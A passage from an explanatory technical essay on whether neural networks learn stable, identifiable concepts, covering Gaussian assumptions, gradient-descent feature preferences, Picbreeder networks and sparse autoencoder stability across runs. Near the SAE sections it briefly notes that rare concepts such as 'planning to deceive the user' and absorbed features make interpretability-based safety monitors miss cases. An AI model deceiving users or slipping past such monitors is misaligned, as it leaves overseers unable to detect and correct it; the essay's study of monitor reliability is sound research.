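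The result is also weaker than the linear identifiability in the cup and knife example. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, while the last layer has a few thousand numbers. The matrix *A* then has far more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. Some combinations must therefore share directions, and a probe for a particular variable may not exist. The theorem also covers only the vector that the model multiplies by the token vectors, not the middle layers, where researchers often look for concepts.

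### Checking the assumptions on real data

An engineer cannot use any of these theorems to check whether its assumptions hold for a given set of photographs. Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone cannot show whether the latent variables of the real world are Gaussian. They give two reasons to expect that they are, which they describe as arguments rather than evidence. A Gaussian distribution requires the fewest assumptions about a variable beyond its mean and variance, and quantities that add up many small influences tend towards a Gaussian.

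Whether a latent variable is Gaussian depends partly on its units. If a cup is equally likely to be anywhere on the table, its position in centimetres isn't Gaussian, but converting each position to its percentile and then to the corresponding value on a bell curve makes it so. The theorem could apply to the converted position, provided that the cup's random movements are equally large everywhere on the new scale. That depends on how the cup moves, and no choice of units can guarantee it. Other latent variables aren't Gaussian on any scale. Whether an object is a cup or a knife has only two values, and the directions in which a knife can point form a circle. Klindt and colleagues list dependent and non-Euclidean variables among the open questions.

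The usual reply is that the guarantees hold approximately and that experiments in known worlds show how they degrade. The error bound for LeJEPA covers training that doesn't reach the minimum loss, but it assumes the Gaussian world and doesn't limit the error in any other. An engineer also can't calculate the bound without knowing *ρ*, because the minimum loss depends on it. The footprint theorem similarly tolerates errors in the estimated effects but assumes that the true footprints differ.

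We can learn somewhat more from experiments in known worlds, because they can break the assumptions. In the two-dimensional worlds, recovery was best when the latent variables were Gaussian and declined gradually as their distribution became less Gaussian. Recovery fell much further with the recordings of the robot arm. These results suggest that small departures from the assumptions are harmless, but that realistic behaviour may depart from them by more than that. However, the non-Gaussian cases had at most two latent variables, and the experiments can't show how a representation of ordinary photographs would fare.

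On real data, an engineer can still check whether the learned numbers are close to Gaussian. If they are far from it, the theorem's conditions don't hold. LeJEPA's output on ImageNet was about 50 times closer to Gaussian than the layers that feed it, but still more than 100 times further from Gaussian than a true Gaussian sample of the same size. Passing this test doesn't prove that the model has recovered the underlying variables, because a Gaussian representation can still be badly distorted, as in the spiral world.

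Measuring some of the variables directly is more informative. The engineer could record the cup's true position in a few hundred pictures, fit a linear probe on half of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicted the position accurately, the engineer could use it to read the cup's position from that representation in similar pictures, whether or not the kitchen's variables are Gaussian. The test wouldn't show how well the network had recovered the knife's position, or any other variable that nobody measured.

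## Which features training favours when nobody states a preference

Engineers usually pick an architecture, start the weights at small random values and run gradient descent, without first proving what the network should assume about the world. The network ends up with one of the many sets of concepts that fit the data. An unbiased learner couldn't choose among these sets, so the training procedure must be supplying a preference, which may not be the one the engineers would have picked.

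### What gradient descent prefers

Suppose a network without hidden layers learns to tell stars from moons using two signals. Location is 3 for a star and −3 for a moon, and shape is 1 for a star and −1 for a moon. The output is *w₁* × location + *w₂* × shape, and it should be 1 for a star and −1 for a moon. Any weights with 3*w₁* + *w₂* = 1 fit perfectly, including (0, 1), which uses only shape. But each weight's gradient is proportional to its signal, so gradient descent starting from zero changes the weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and stops at (0.3, 0.1). Of all the perfect solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, although the loss contains no penalty on weights. Location now contributes 0.9 of a star's output and shape 0.1. If a star is moved to the moons' side, the output is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the network classifies it as a moon.

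A feature's frequency also affects how quickly a network learns it. Suppose one useful feature is 1 or −1 in every picture, and another is 1 or −1 in 1% of pictures and 0 in the rest. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the first feature's weight but only 0.1% in the second's. After 50 steps, the network has learned 99.5% of the first weight and 5% of the second. The second weight takes about 5,300 steps to reach 99.5%. If engineers stop training when the average loss looks good, the network may have barely begun to learn the rare feature.

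Adding a layer can make a network learn some features before others, even when they are equally common. In a linear network with two layers, the strength *s* of a learned association is the product of one weight from each layer, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the two weights start out equal, *s* grows at the rate 2*s*(*λ* − *s*), where *λ* is the correct strength. If two associations have correct strengths of 1 and 0.2 and both start at 0.001, then by time 6 the stronger one is 99% complete and the weaker one 5%. With a single layer, both would be 99.8% complete. For a while, the two-layer network behaves as if the data contained only one association. Mathematicians call such a solution low-rank because it uses few independent directions.

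These calculations describe linear networks. In nonlinear ones, "simple functions first" is a useful rule of thumb, but simplicity has no single meaning. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where one compact rule gives every answer. The network fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve at least 99% of the problems it had not seen, a delay known as grokking. The network evidently memorised the answers long before it learned the rule. Gradient descent seems to favour features that are large, frequent and easy to compute from the input, which are not always part of the shortest explanation.

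### How an easy feature suppresses another

In contrastive learning, several features may each be enough to match two views of a picture. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) defines feature suppression as using some predictive features and ignoring others. The optimiser, the architecture and the matching task itself all contribute to it.

*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) uses a controlled test called MNIST RandBit to show which features training favours. The test attaches a random number to each picture of a handwritten digit as an extra channel. Both views of a picture carry the same number, so the network can match them by the digit, the number or both. The more bits the number has, the fewer pictures share it.

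Suppose the network has to pick the match from 1,001 candidates and can rule out every candidate that differs in something it encodes. Its lowest possible loss is then roughly as follows.

| What the network encodes | Wrong candidates left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| The digit | 100 | 4.62 |
| A 5-bit number | 31 | 3.47 |
| A 10-bit number | 1 | 0.68 |
| The digit and a 10-bit number | 0.1 | 0.09 |

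Learning the digit first would lower the loss by 2.29, but learning it after the 10-bit number lowers the loss by only 0.59. Learning the easy feature first therefore removes most of the benefit of learning the useful one.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) ran this test and found that extra bits made the suppression of the digit worse, while a longer representation vector eased it. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that an irrelevant feature suppresses the class feature when the vector is too short for both and the irrelevant feature has the larger variance. A bigger network can therefore reduce the suppression, but it doesn't remove the preference.

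Random bits are artificial, but photographs contain similar cues, such as a watermark or the overall colour mix. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* notes that networks learn colour at the expense of object class unless engineers change the colours of the views. To do this, engineers must know which cue is competing with the one they want. Changing the matching task can also alter which features a network learns, but *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* found that learning one feature better often meant learning another worse. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links the same problem to CLIP, which can give very similar vectors to pictures with different meanings. Adding a reconstruction loss helps because it rewards the network for capturing details that matching ignores, but this takes too much computation at CLIP's scale.

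Grass behind a cow is a cue of this kind, because two crops of a photograph usually share it. The 2026 tests by Gairola and colleagues on unusual combinations of objects fit this account. More training data didn't narrow the gap they measured, perhaps because it mostly repeated the usual pairings. Rare concepts are also harder to learn because they have little effect on the average loss. If a concept appears in one picture in 10,000 and learning it lowers the loss on that picture by 1, the average loss falls by only 0.0001. This may partly explain why careful selection of the training pictures helped DINOv3 so much at recognising species.

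### Two networks that draw the same picture

Shifted data can expose a network's reliance on a shortcut by causing it to give wrong answers. But two networks could give the same answer to every possible input while computing those answers differently, and no such test could tell them apart. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would produce the next generation.

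Each Picbreeder picture comes from its own small neural network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then made the next 15 by randomly altering the parents' networks and, if there were several parents, combining them. Networks began small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Different lines of descent led to pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

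Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the original picture, using all 256 × 256 pixels for 100,000 steps. The resulting picture looked the same as the original. This is supervised regression, but the targets are the picture's own pixels, so it resembles reconstruction.

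Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display those values as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and the neurons produce only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained copy, the patterns are irregular through 12 layers, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation. It is unified because one mechanism serves wherever it is needed, and factored because independent properties can change separately. They call the second a fractured entangled representation. It handles one regularity through several disconnected mechanisms, and changing one property disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the second kind.

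The function |*x*|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use as a test case, shows what fracture means. Two small networks might compute

*f*(*x*) = *k*[max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)]  and  *g*(*x*) = *k₁* max(0, *x*) + *k₂* max(0, −*x*)

When all three constants are 1, both networks output |*x*| for every input. Changing *k* to 0.5 halves the slope on both sides, while changing *k₁* to 0.5 halves it only on the right and breaks the symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as two representations that are equivalent on observations but differ under intervention.

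Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time in the picture networks. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight changes the angle of the stem. Varying single weights in the trained skull network usually breaks the symmetry in disorderly ways, and in the trained apple network, a weight that changes the fruit's size also changes the stem. The researchers chose which of these sweeps to show, but they tried to present both kinds of network at their best and published the complete set.

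Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the order of discovery. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture, and its loss did not reward using one mechanism for both sides. They suspect that a language model learning arithmetic and calculus at the same time similarly develops separate arithmetic for each. They expect fractured models to generalise poorly where data are sparse, to be worse at producing new variations, and to learn new material less easily.

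### What one picture can show about large models

The trained network probably doesn't look disorderly just because its neurons don't line up with its natural features. When the researchers transformed each layer to its principal components, the directions along which its values vary most, the patterns became only slightly more orderly. Varying weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, also distorted the trained skull but left the evolved one symmetric. Networks with ReLU, a standard activation function, were disorderly too.

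Scale is a more serious problem. A network that draws one skull sees one example of a symmetric face and can easily store the two halves separately. Training on millions of faces favours a shared mechanism more strongly. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify such a representation and suggest training one network on many skulls, but they didn't run the experiment. They answer that a single picture represents everything a model can do because it covers every possible input, and that examples will always be scarce at the frontier of knowledge. The first point explains why the network is convenient to study, but it doesn't show that large models are organised in the same way.

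Their direct evidence from large models is thin. GPT-3 correctly totalled pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this error. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th numbers in a list but failed all three times with the words of a sentence. The model may use two separate mechanisms for one operation, or grammar may make the second task harder. Six answers are too few to tell which. Their better evidence concerns the Othello model, which tracks the board partly through many narrow rules, such as one that applies only when three particular squares are involved.

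Other work suggests that transformers can represent independent parts of their data separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that representing five independent parts with three states each takes 243 numbers if the model tracks every combination, but only 10 if it tracks each part separately. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), small transformers learned from sequences produced by interacting hidden processes. In one test with two processes, a linear readout of the model's beliefs about each had an *R*² of 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 after, so the final figure alone overstates what the model learned. Separate directions in a model's vectors are evidence that it represents the parts separately, but they don't show whether its weights contain one mechanism or several copies of it.

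The comparison also favours Picbreeder because of how its images were bred. Its program produced each generation by making small random changes to a parent, and visitors saw the results. If such changes ruined a network's image, visitors would have seen few attractive offspring from it. Varying one weight at a time therefore tests a property that breeding tends to select for and gradient descent does not. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that open-ended search favours networks that are easy to adapt. So the skulls are better evidence that selection shapes a representation than that gradient descent is defective.

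### Adding the missing preference

Follow-up studies have tried to get more orderly networks from gradient descent. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained most of its weights, and some symmetric features returned. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three other pruning methods did not have this effect at the same network size. For each picture, the benefit peaked at a particular network depth.

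The score is the share of weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. All three rival methods scored zero, and the new one scored at least 5%. However, a weight that has almost no effect also passes this test, so the score measures robustness as well as organisation. The symmetric patterns are the more convincing result.

Sheppard and colleagues added an explicit preference for regularity. A second network, an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, tries to compress the main network's activations, and the main network minimises

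loss = task loss + *λ* × reconstruction error of the autoencoder

The researchers rescale the activations first, so the main network can't lower the penalty just by shrinking them. They also update the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones. With this penalty, a network drawing the butterfly developed visibly more regular features. On division modulo 97, the fastest version solved the unseen problems in about a twelfth of the steps needed with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This counts only the main network's steps, not the compute used to train the autoencoder. Modular division also has an unusually regular solution, so favouring regularity may help less elsewhere.

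Lehman and Stanley tested whether orderly networks keep old knowledge better. They fine-tuned a network to change part of a picture, such as opening the skull's mouth, then trained it back to the original. They repeated this cycle 30 times and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks forgot less than the conventionally trained ones on all four changes that suited their organisation. Every network forgot badly when the change was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks also increased forgetting, so their advantage depends on more than having the right weight available.

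Those four changes came from varying weights in the Picbreeder networks, which gave those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to produce two new series of changes, one making the nose smaller and one changing the mouth's opening. The Picbreeder network again forgot less, although they report that some other edits they tried worked less well.

### Search without a target still has preferences

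Picbreeder had no fixed target, so visitors could abandon a picture of an egg when it began to look like a teapot. But they chose which pictures to breed at every step. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry and other regularities beautiful, which would have given symmetric networks more descendants. Human taste therefore strongly influenced selection, even though nobody stated an objective. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to explain the networks Picbreeder produced. In a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues cite, the same kind of algorithm produced more bloated networks than the originals when given Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets.

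Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley developed, goes further and rewards difference alone. It scores a candidate *x* by its average distance to the *k* most similar results found so far:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *d*(*x*, *xᵢ*)

If earlier robots in a maze stopped 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor and *k* is 2, a robot that stops at 1.5 metres scores 0.5, its average distance from the two nearest earlier stops, while one that stops at 5 metres scores 3.5. The search doesn't need to be told where the exit is, but someone has to choose the distance measure *d*, which determines which differences count. If *d* compares pictures pixel by pixel, fresh random static always counts as new. If it compares only outlines, changes of colour don't affect the score.

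A rerun of Picbreeder indicates that difference by itself achieves little. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced the visitors with a vision-language model and compared its pictures with the historical ones and with pictures produced by random choices. One score measures how well the collection covers 1,824 everyday things, and the other two measure how much the pictures vary in appearance and in their captions.

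| Who chose | Everyday things | Variety of appearance | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 assigned personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model's pictures were hardly more varied than the random ones, but they looked more like recognisable things. With 1,000 personalities, the model scored higher than people on caption variety, but its collections were full of psychedelic patterns that Earle and colleagues liken to images that fool a classifier. A search that maximised this score would probably produce more of these patterns. The study measured only the pictures, not the networks' internal organisation, so it can't show whether human choice made the skull network orderly.

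A person may not have to make every choice. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), rewards defined by the researchers replaced the visitors' taste. Evolution with an explicit reward for compositionality produced pictures with unified features, while a reward for structure produced more disjointed ones.

Even a preference for unified, factored representations can leave several candidates. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, the function |*x*| is identical to a triangle wave that repeats every 2 units. Both descriptions are orderly, and each has a natural way to vary, the first by slope and the second by frequency. But at *x* = 2, |*x*| is 2 and the triangle wave is 0. They say the better choice may depend on what the experimenter intended.

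## Whether extracted concepts stay the same across runs and further training

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a concept in a trained network's vectors if they have labelled examples of it. To find concepts that nobody thought of in advance, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vectors. This is a second round of learning without labels and has its own selection biases, so the concepts it finds depend on the SAE as well as on the network. An engineer who wants to monitor one of these concepts needs to know whether another SAE would also find it and whether it would remain after further training of the network.

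### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model's vector may have a few thousand numbers, but the model probably distinguishes far more concepts than that, so a single number often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE assumes that each concept has its own direction and that only a few concepts are active in any one input. It learns a dictionary with more entries than the vector has numbers, and handles a vector *h* in four steps:

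1. The encoder computes *Wh + b*, which gives one number for each dictionary entry.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. TopK keeps only the *k* largest. The older L1 method sets negative numbers to zero and uses a penalty to push the others down.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number *zⱼ*, the entry's activation, by the entry's direction *dⱼ*, a vector of length one. The sum, usually with a learned constant added, is the reconstruction *ĥ*.
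4. The optimiser adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the loss.

With the L1 method, the loss is

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*zⱼ*|

TopK already limits the number of active entries, so it needs only the first term.

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can write *h* exactly as 3 times the first entry plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The activations add up to 7 and 5 respectively, so the L1 penalty favours the single entry, as does TopK with *k* = 1. The vector doesn't show whether the model treats it as one concept or two. The result depends on the preference for few active entries, which people choose, along with the size of the dictionary, the value of *k* or *λ*, and the text.

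### Measuring stability between runs

The entries of a dictionary have no meaningful order, so entry 5 in one run may correspond to entry 900 in another. Researchers therefore pair the entries of two dictionaries one to one, using the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Stability is the average over the pairs:

stability = (1/*n*) max Σᵢ *dᵢ*·*d′*(partner of *i*)

The maximum is over all possible pairings of the *n* entries. Suppose that two runs, A and B, produce three entries each, with these similarities:

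| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives a total of 2.10, the highest of the six possible pairings, so the stability is 0.70. Comparing the entries in the order listed would have given 0.18.

The average doesn't show that two entries recurred and one didn't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that real entries also tend to fall into a well-matched group and a badly matched one, so they count shared entries instead. An entry is shared if its encoder weights and its dictionary direction both match it to the same entry in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this count alongside two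 looser measures, which compare each entry with its nearest neighbour in the other run. In the example, counting from run A, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour is 0.83 and every entry passes 0.7, because A2 and A3 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour. The looser measures therefore don't detect that run B has one entry where run A has two.

Even the stricter count can match entries that represent different things. If one run's entries are position and brightness, and the other run's are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, each entry has a cosine of 0.71 with its partner, which is high enough to count as a match.

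A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations either. With *k* = 2, the dictionary in the earlier example can represent (3, 4) with two entries or with one. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different entries on some inputs. They therefore also measure the overlap of active entries, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

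### How much depends on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries. Two with about 33,000 entries each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Comparing more runs matched more entries, but slowly. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

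Many of the unshared entries were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The entry matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. An engineer who trains only one SAE may therefore miss a concept that the same method would have found with another seed.

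Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active entries, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. But in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that TopK was among the most stable types on Pythia 160M, with an average cosine of 0.80. They used a dictionary half as large and vectors from a different part of the model, and chose the settings that made each type most stable. They also averaged cosines instead of counting shared entries, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of entries reappeared. Together, the two studies don't show that either sparsity rule is generally more stable.

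In both studies, an entry's stability depends on how often it is active, though less regularly in the first. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, entries active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. The weaker match among rare entries is a problem for safety monitoring, because a concept such as "planning to deceive the user" is presumably rare in ordinary text.

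An engineer with a single dictionary can estimate which entries are likely to be stable, meaning that they reappear when training is repeated with a different seed. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicted this using six statistics from one run. Given one stable and one unstable entry, its predictor ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each entry was active. The share of stable entries depended heavily on the number of active entries per vector. It was about 64% with 64 active entries and 56% with 128, but close to zero with 256.

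Concepts extracted from image models also change between runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, report that popular SAEs often have a stability of only 0.4 to 0.5. The second most important concept for recognising rabbits in one run had no close counterpart in another.

### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change its concepts. In feature splitting, several specific entries in a larger dictionary replace a general entry from a smaller one. In feature absorption, the general entry remains but stops responding to some of its examples. Paulo and Belrose describe a case in which an entry for words that start with L stays inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own entry.

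The sparsity penalty can lead a general entry to stop activating on some of the words it should cover. Suppose the model's vector for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, *l* for "starts with L" and *r* for "lion". Two separate entries would each have an activation of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A merged entry, (*l* + *r*)/√2, reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by using the merged entry for "lion" and the general "starts with L" entry for other words. A monitor built on the general entry would then miss "lion", and an "animal" monitor might miss cows in the same way.

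Absorption probably isn't the main reason runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with longer training, while agreement between their runs improved. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test wasn't designed for the part of the model they studied.

Splitting may be partly reversible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. With 512 entries, one entry for the prefix "a" detected 96% of the words starting with "ab". With 2,048 entries, the closest equivalent detected only 24% of them, because "ab" had its own entry. In much larger dictionaries, a general entry for "a" returned. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active entries as the largest, so this kind of splitting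 may mainly result from allowing too few active entries.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A code is the list of activations for one vector. The spark of a dictionary *D* is the smallest number of entries that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero without all the weights being zero. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, each vector has at most one code that uses *m* or fewer entries. If two such codes *z* and *z′* gave the same vector, then *D*(*z* − *z′*) = 0, and *z* − *z′* would use at most 2*m* entries. Any set of 2*m* or fewer entries is linearly independent, so *z* − *z′* must be zero and the two codes must be identical.

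The three entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, since any two are linearly independent but all three together are not. If each vector has one active entry, its code is unique because the spark is greater than 2. If two active entries are allowed, the spark would have to be greater than 4 to meet the condition, and the vector (3, 4) has two codes.

This result takes the dictionary as known. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show when the data also determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its entries. Their guarantee tolerates noise, with an error that grows in proportion to it, but it requires data that cover enough combinations of entries. For *n* entries with *m* active, a sufficient number of vectors is

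*N* = *n*(*m* − 1)·C(*n*, *m*) + *n*

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* entries from *n*. For 16 entries with 3 active, this comes to 17,936. For 4,096 entries with 40 active, the size that Nelson and colleagues used, it is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem then gives no guarantee.

A dictionary of random directions almost always satisfies the spark condition if its vectors contain at least 2*m* numbers, and even Pythia 160M's vectors have 768. But trained dictionaries aren't random, and Nelson and colleagues note that they often contain pairs of nearly opposite entries because ordinary activations can't be negative. An exactly opposite pair cancels out, which reduces the spark to 2, and an exact duplicate has the same effect. Nobody has an efficient general way to check the condition for a large dictionary.

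Real vectors may violate the other assumptions too. Two concepts may always occur together, and some concepts may not correspond to single directions. SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, and their training may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The number of concepts in a model is also unknown, so Song and colleagues used artificial data to test what happens when the number of learned entries doesn't match the number of true ones. With 160 entries for 80 true ones, the learned entries matched the truth at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several entries could represent the same true one and the duplicates differed between runs. With 80 entries for 800 true ones, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

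Garfinkle and Hillar prove that some dictionary entries can still be recoverable even if the dictionary fails the spark condition or the learner overestimates the dictionary's size.

### Methods that make dictionaries more consistent

Each proposed remedy makes training favour some solutions over others. Archetypal SAEs require every entry to be a weighted average of real data points, with positive weights that add up to one. In practice, the method averages a smaller set of cluster centres instead of individual data points. A relaxed version lets entries move slightly outside the range of these averages. Fel and colleagues report that it reconstructs image vectors about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and is much more stable. Some of that stability presumably comes from restricting every run to the same region.

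*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) introduces ordered SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct each vector using only the dictionary entries before a randomly chosen cutoff. Early entries are available more often, so training puts the most useful concepts there. On artificial data with 100 true entries, the average match with the truth rose from 0.48 for a standard SAE to 0.81 for an ordered one. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the leading entries were more stable than those of a similar method that orders entries in groups. Past a point between 1,024 and 2,048 entries, they were less stable than that method's, as was the dictionary as a whole on average.

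Nelson and colleagues changed a TopK SAE in three steps. They first allowed negative activations, so that one entry can cover two opposite directions. They then penalised overlap between entries that are likely to be active together. Finally, they replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines its output five times.

| Version | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: active entries | Pythia 160M: dictionary | Pythia 160M: active entries | DINOv2: dictionary | DINOv2: active entries |
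|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With the overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The full method is almost perfectly stable on the simpler of two artificial data sets, but less stable than plain TopK on both real models. It still has the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation. Allowing negative activations was the most reliable improvement.

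Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the learned encoder in *Beyond SAEs*. An encoder has to use one matrix for all vectors, which can give the wrong activations when entries overlap. If it multiplied (3, 4) by each of the three entries above, it would get 3, 4 and 5. TopK with *k* = 2 would keep 4 and 5, and the reconstruction would be (3, 8). Their method, ConSDL, uses sparse coding, which searches for the best activations for each vector separately. It then recalculates the selected activations without the L1 penalty, which shrinks them, and uses the new values to update the dictionary. A further term discourages entries that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

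Across two image models and two language models, ConSDL averaged 0.84 for dictionary consistency and 0.78 for the correlation between matched activations. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six existing SAE types, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the strongest existing type on each measure, so the main improvement is in activation correlation. ConSDL takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models with vectors of 768 numbers.

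A more stable dictionary can contain different concepts from a less stable one. On CLIP, ConSDL learned about 9,000 consistent entries, compared with 4,000 for an L1-type SAE. The SAE had one entry for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. An engineer who wants to detect beer would have to decide which of ConSDL's entries to combine.

### Whether there is a true list to find

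Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's entries are a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, not a complete list of the concepts the model uses. If such a list existed and SAEs could find it, separate runs should converge on it, but Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less as the dictionaries grew.

The other reading is that the list exists and SAEs are bad at finding it. Experiments with artificial data support at least the claim that SAEs are bad at finding it. Researchers generate these data from a known list, yet ordinary SAEs still disagree with each other. In the test by Nelson and colleagues, two TopK runs matched at only 0.61, while the full method reached 0.999. Disagreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that no true list exists. The success of the better methods on artificial data doesn't show that real models have a true list either, because the artificial data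 were built from one.

Peng and colleagues tried to test more directly whether such a list exists. They assume that a model builds each vector from a few "atomic" features, and prove that if the inputs cover enough combinations of these features, no other dictionary is as efficient. Any smaller dictionary that reproduces the vectors exactly would need at least twice as many active entries for some inputs. They also prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should, under further conditions, recover the most common ones. Larger SAEs should then keep the common entries of smaller ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both sets of texts.

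In one set of experiments, about 70% of the entries in a 4,096-entry SAE had matches in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their entries, while sets of principal components shared at most 15% and usually none. These results are evidence against the view that SAE entries are arbitrary. They also fit the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found with 131,000 entries, since a very large dictionary contains many rare concepts.

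The test is not decisive. The theorems contain unknown constants, so they predict that "many" entries will match but not that 70% will, which makes it hard to say what result would have refuted them. SAEs with the same design also share biases, which could produce some of the matches even without atoms. Peng and colleagues compared sizes and data sets rather than seeds, and embedding models may differ from models that generate text.

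A third possibility is that a group of entries is stable although its members are not. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable entries carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable entry has little effect. Unstable entries mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Together they span a reproducible low-dimensional space, but the axes within it differ between runs, as with the rotated position and brightness. An engineer could therefore monitor the whole group but shouldn't attach a meaning to any one entry.

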